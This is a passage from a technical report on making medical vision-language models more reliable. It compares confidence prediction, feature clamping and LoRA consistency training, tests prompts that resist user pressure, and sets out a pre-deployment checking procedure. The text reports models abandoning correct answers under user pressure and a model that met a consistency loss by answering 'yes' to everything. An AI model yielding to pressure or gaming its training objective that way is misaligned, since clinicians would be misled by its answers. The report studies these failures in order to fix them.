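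Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, compared several ways of predicting which answers are right. They trained two small models on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, and measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures are AUROCs:

| Method | Qwen3-VL-2B | MedGemma-1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.54 | 0.51 |
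| Several prompts combined | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Classifiers reading the model's internal numbers | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Combining prompts worked little better than chance. Xie and colleagues group this method with prompts that ask a model to check itself, so the wording that varied may have been the request for a check rather than the medical question. If so, the result is only indirect evidence about paraphrases.

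Sampling eight answers takes about eight times as much computing as generating one. The classifiers need only one answer, which is run through the model again, but they also need labelled examples and access to the model's internal numbers. Those examples came from the same collection as the test questions. On six other collections, the classifiers' average AUROC fell to 0.67 for Qwen and 0.65 for MedGemma.

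### Switching off a feature

To clamp a feature is to hold its activation at a fixed value. Sadanandan and Behzadan clamped feature 3818 to zero for every question, by removing its pattern from the model's internal numbers at layer 17:

new list = list − activation × pattern

This added about 12 milliseconds to a 624-millisecond run, and the autoencoder used 128 MB of memory. On the 4,407 Boston questions, clamping removed contradictions from about 212 but made the model wrong on about 57 more. Clamping and the template together removed contradictions from about 282 and made the model wrong on about 93 more.

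Clamping made the answers slightly more dependent on the image. The share of answers that stayed the same when a blank image replaced the original fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, and the share that changed when another patient's film replaced it rose from 30.8% to 32.4%. The template had almost no effect on either share.

Clamping feature 3818 helped most when the rewording changed how the question asked about presence or absence, cutting the flip rate from 28.4% to 17.6%. For synonyms, the rate fell only from 7.2% to 5.8%. Some of the flips that clamping prevented may have been reasonable, because the presence/absence category may contain paraphrases that change the question's meaning. Clamping any of four other features that change a lot between wordings also cut the flip rate by at least 18%.

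Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't check whether the additional errors were missed diseases or false alarms. If the feature encourages "no" answers, removing it should produce more "yes" answers, and a hospital would have to choose its threshold again. Clamping also requires access to the model's internal computations, which companies usually don't provide for closed models.

### Retraining for consistency

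In their adapter study, Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned MedGemma-4B with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small sets of added parameters, called adapters. The adapters were in layers 15–19 and had 4.38 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model. The training data were 500 pairs of paraphrased yes/no questions with known answers.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the researchers want. The researchers first used a loss that only penalised differences between the model's answers to the two wordings. The model soon learned to answer "yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. The loss did not penalise this, because the answers to both wordings were always the same.

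They therefore combined two losses:

total loss = consistency loss + λ × accuracy loss

The consistency loss is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p and q are the probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1, it simplifies to:

consistency loss = ½ × (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

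The accuracy loss is −ln(probability of the correct answer), added over the two wordings. The researchers set λ to 1, which weights the two losses equally. This is how the losses work out for three invented models:

| Model's behaviour | Consistency loss | Accuracy loss, diseased film | Accuracy loss, healthy film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "yes" 99% every time | 0 | 0.02 | 9.21 |
| Gives the correct answer 80% under both wordings | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
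| Gives the correct answer 80% under one wording and 40% under the other | 0.36 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The model that always says "yes" scores as well on consistency as the one that is usually right. When the accuracy loss is included, the always-"yes" model has an average total loss of about 4.6, compared with 0.45 for the accurate model and 1.50 for the inconsistent one.

With the combined loss, the flip rate on 158 Boston questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the average change in log odds between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a difference that could easily be chance. On 250 Spanish questions, half of which had the correct answer "yes", the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

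PSF-Med compares the adapters on much larger sets, along with a version that has them in all 34 layers. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the flip rate per paraphrase:

| Version of MedGemma-4B | Boston | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3%, 6.7% | 59.0%, 13.1% | 57.2%, 12.7% |
| Adapters in five layers | 89.9%, 4.2% | 82.1%, 7.5% | 74.7%, 8.5% |
| Adapters in all layers | 84.3%, 3.3% | 40.0%, 10.3% | 53.5%, 5.8% |

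The adapters may have gained 23 points on the Spanish films mostly by making the model more likely to answer "yes". Always answering "yes" would score about 81% on those films, and the gain on the balanced Spanish set was only 3 points. Putting adapters in all layers gave the lowest flip rate in Boston but lowered accuracy in Spain by 19 points. Sadanandan and Behzadan suspect that this version memorised patterns in the text.

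The most serious drawback may be that the model relies less on the image. In a later test, the retrained versions gave far more answers that stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed. The accuracy term in the training loss prevents a model from giving one answer to everything, but doesn't stop it from learning which answers usually go with which questions. Adding training pairs in which two films need opposite answers to the same question might help, because the model couldn't get both right from the text alone.

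Retraining against a single cue can also lower a model's scores, as happened when Vu and Balloccu trained a model not to cite missing brain scans.

### Filtering out opinions

Pressure from a user needs a different remedy because the wording contains a claim that the model may adopt. Xu and colleagues tested VIPER, a prompt with two steps within one reply. The model first summarises the image and the medical facts, leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and other people's opinions. It then takes the role of a medical expert and must cite what is visible before choosing an answer.

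They measured resistance, the share of cases in which a model had given way to pressure but kept its correct answer with the new prompt. These are averages for 16 models, calculated from the published results:

| Added instruction | Resistance |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 24.5% |
| Focus on the image | 24.9% |
| Act as a confident expert | 35.8% |
| VIPER | 40.6% |

Models still gave way in about 59% of these cases with VIPER, and its lead over the simple expert role depends on one doubtful result. Resistance for Qwen2.5-VL-32B is 94.7% in the main results but 18.8% in the appendix. With the lower figure, VIPER's average falls to 35.8%, the same as for the expert role. For MedDR and LLaVA-13B, the figures labelled in the appendix as resistance with VIPER are almost exactly 100% minus the rates at which these models gave way without it, so they may not be results for VIPER.

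In the appendix figures, VIPER worked best against warnings about ethical and economic consequences, with 55.0% resistance. It worked worst when a senior expert objected (20.3%) or the message named a specific wrong option (17.7%). Naming a wrong option is the closest to a doctor mentioning a mistaken suspicion, and MedGemma never resisted it.

Xu and colleagues attribute VIPER's effect to attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Pressure raised the average attention to the user's social cues from 0.045 to 0.076, and VIPER lowered it to 0.052. The other three instructions lowered it nearly as much, to between 0.053 and 0.057, but two of them produced much less resistance than VIPER, so attention doesn't explain why some instructions worked better than others.

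The researchers say that VIPER doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, but their tables give no figures for this. They also tested it only on answers that were correct before the pressure began. Because VIPER filters out other people's opinions, it might also stop a model from accepting a valid correction.

*Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) describes a group of agents, built from the model itself, that clean up noisy text without any retraining. *MedReflect* (2025), which trained text-only medical models to criticise and revise their own answers, reports better accuracy but longer replies, more computing and more delay. It suggests having the model review its answers only when it is very uncertain.

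An easier precaution is to keep the doctor's opinion out of the prompt while leaving in relevant facts such as symptoms. The doctor can ask a neutral question in a new session, note the answer, and only then compare it with their suspicion. The model's agreement is then much better evidence.

### Publishing prompts

These remedies are hard to judge if researchers don't publish their prompts. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist for studies of the accuracy of language models in healthcare, researchers should report the exact text of their prompts, including punctuation. They should also report whether each question had its own session, how they tested and refined the prompts, and how they handled variation between runs. TRIPOD-LLM, a broader reporting guideline for medical research on language models, covers how researchers designed and selected their prompts and what data they used to do so.

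These are rules for reporting, so a study could follow them and still use a single leading prompt. Following them would still be an improvement, because most of the radiology studies that Suh and colleagues reviewed didn't give their full prompts.

Researchers also need to choose prompts, thresholds and other settings on images that are not in the final test. Cheng and colleagues used the same labels to choose how to combine each slide's patches and to score the models. They acknowledge that this inflates the models' accuracy.

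### A procedure for checking a model before clinical use

The following steps combine methods from the studies in this report. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Collect local images.** Use diagnoses that don't come from the model or from the text in the prompt, such as biopsy results or independent readings by radiologists. Include enough healthy and diseased patients for every finding, and put each patient in either a tuning set or a test set.
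2. **Write the prompts.** Ask clinicians for at least five equivalent wordings of each question, its complement, and versions that lean towards disease and towards its absence. Have other clinicians check that the equivalent wordings really have the same answer.
3. **Choose the settings on the tuning set.** Select one wording and one threshold for each finding, then record them with the model version and temperature. Decide now how many missed diseases, false alarms and changed answers would be acceptable.
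4. **Measure the noise.** Run the chosen prompt several times on the test set, with a new session for each question.
5. **Measure the wording effect.** Run every other wording on the same images. For each one, report the number of "yes" answers on diseased and on healthy images, and count refusals separately. A clean result on a small set proves little, since a model with a true flip rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of showing no flips in 300 independent pairs.
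6. **Check that the model uses the image.** Repeat the test with a blank picture, and with images from patients who have the opposite diagnosis.
7. **Add other people's claims.** Test correct and incorrect opinions, and correct and incorrect reports. Include questions that presuppose a finding the image doesn't show. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) offers a pattern for this, with ordinary questions, false suggestions, wrong premises and questions about the wrong type of image.
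8. **Test the whole workflow.** If software will rewrite questions or send disagreements to a doctor, include it in the test and count how many cases the doctor would have to review.
9. **Repeat the check after any change.** A new model version, template or type of scanner can move the threshold again.
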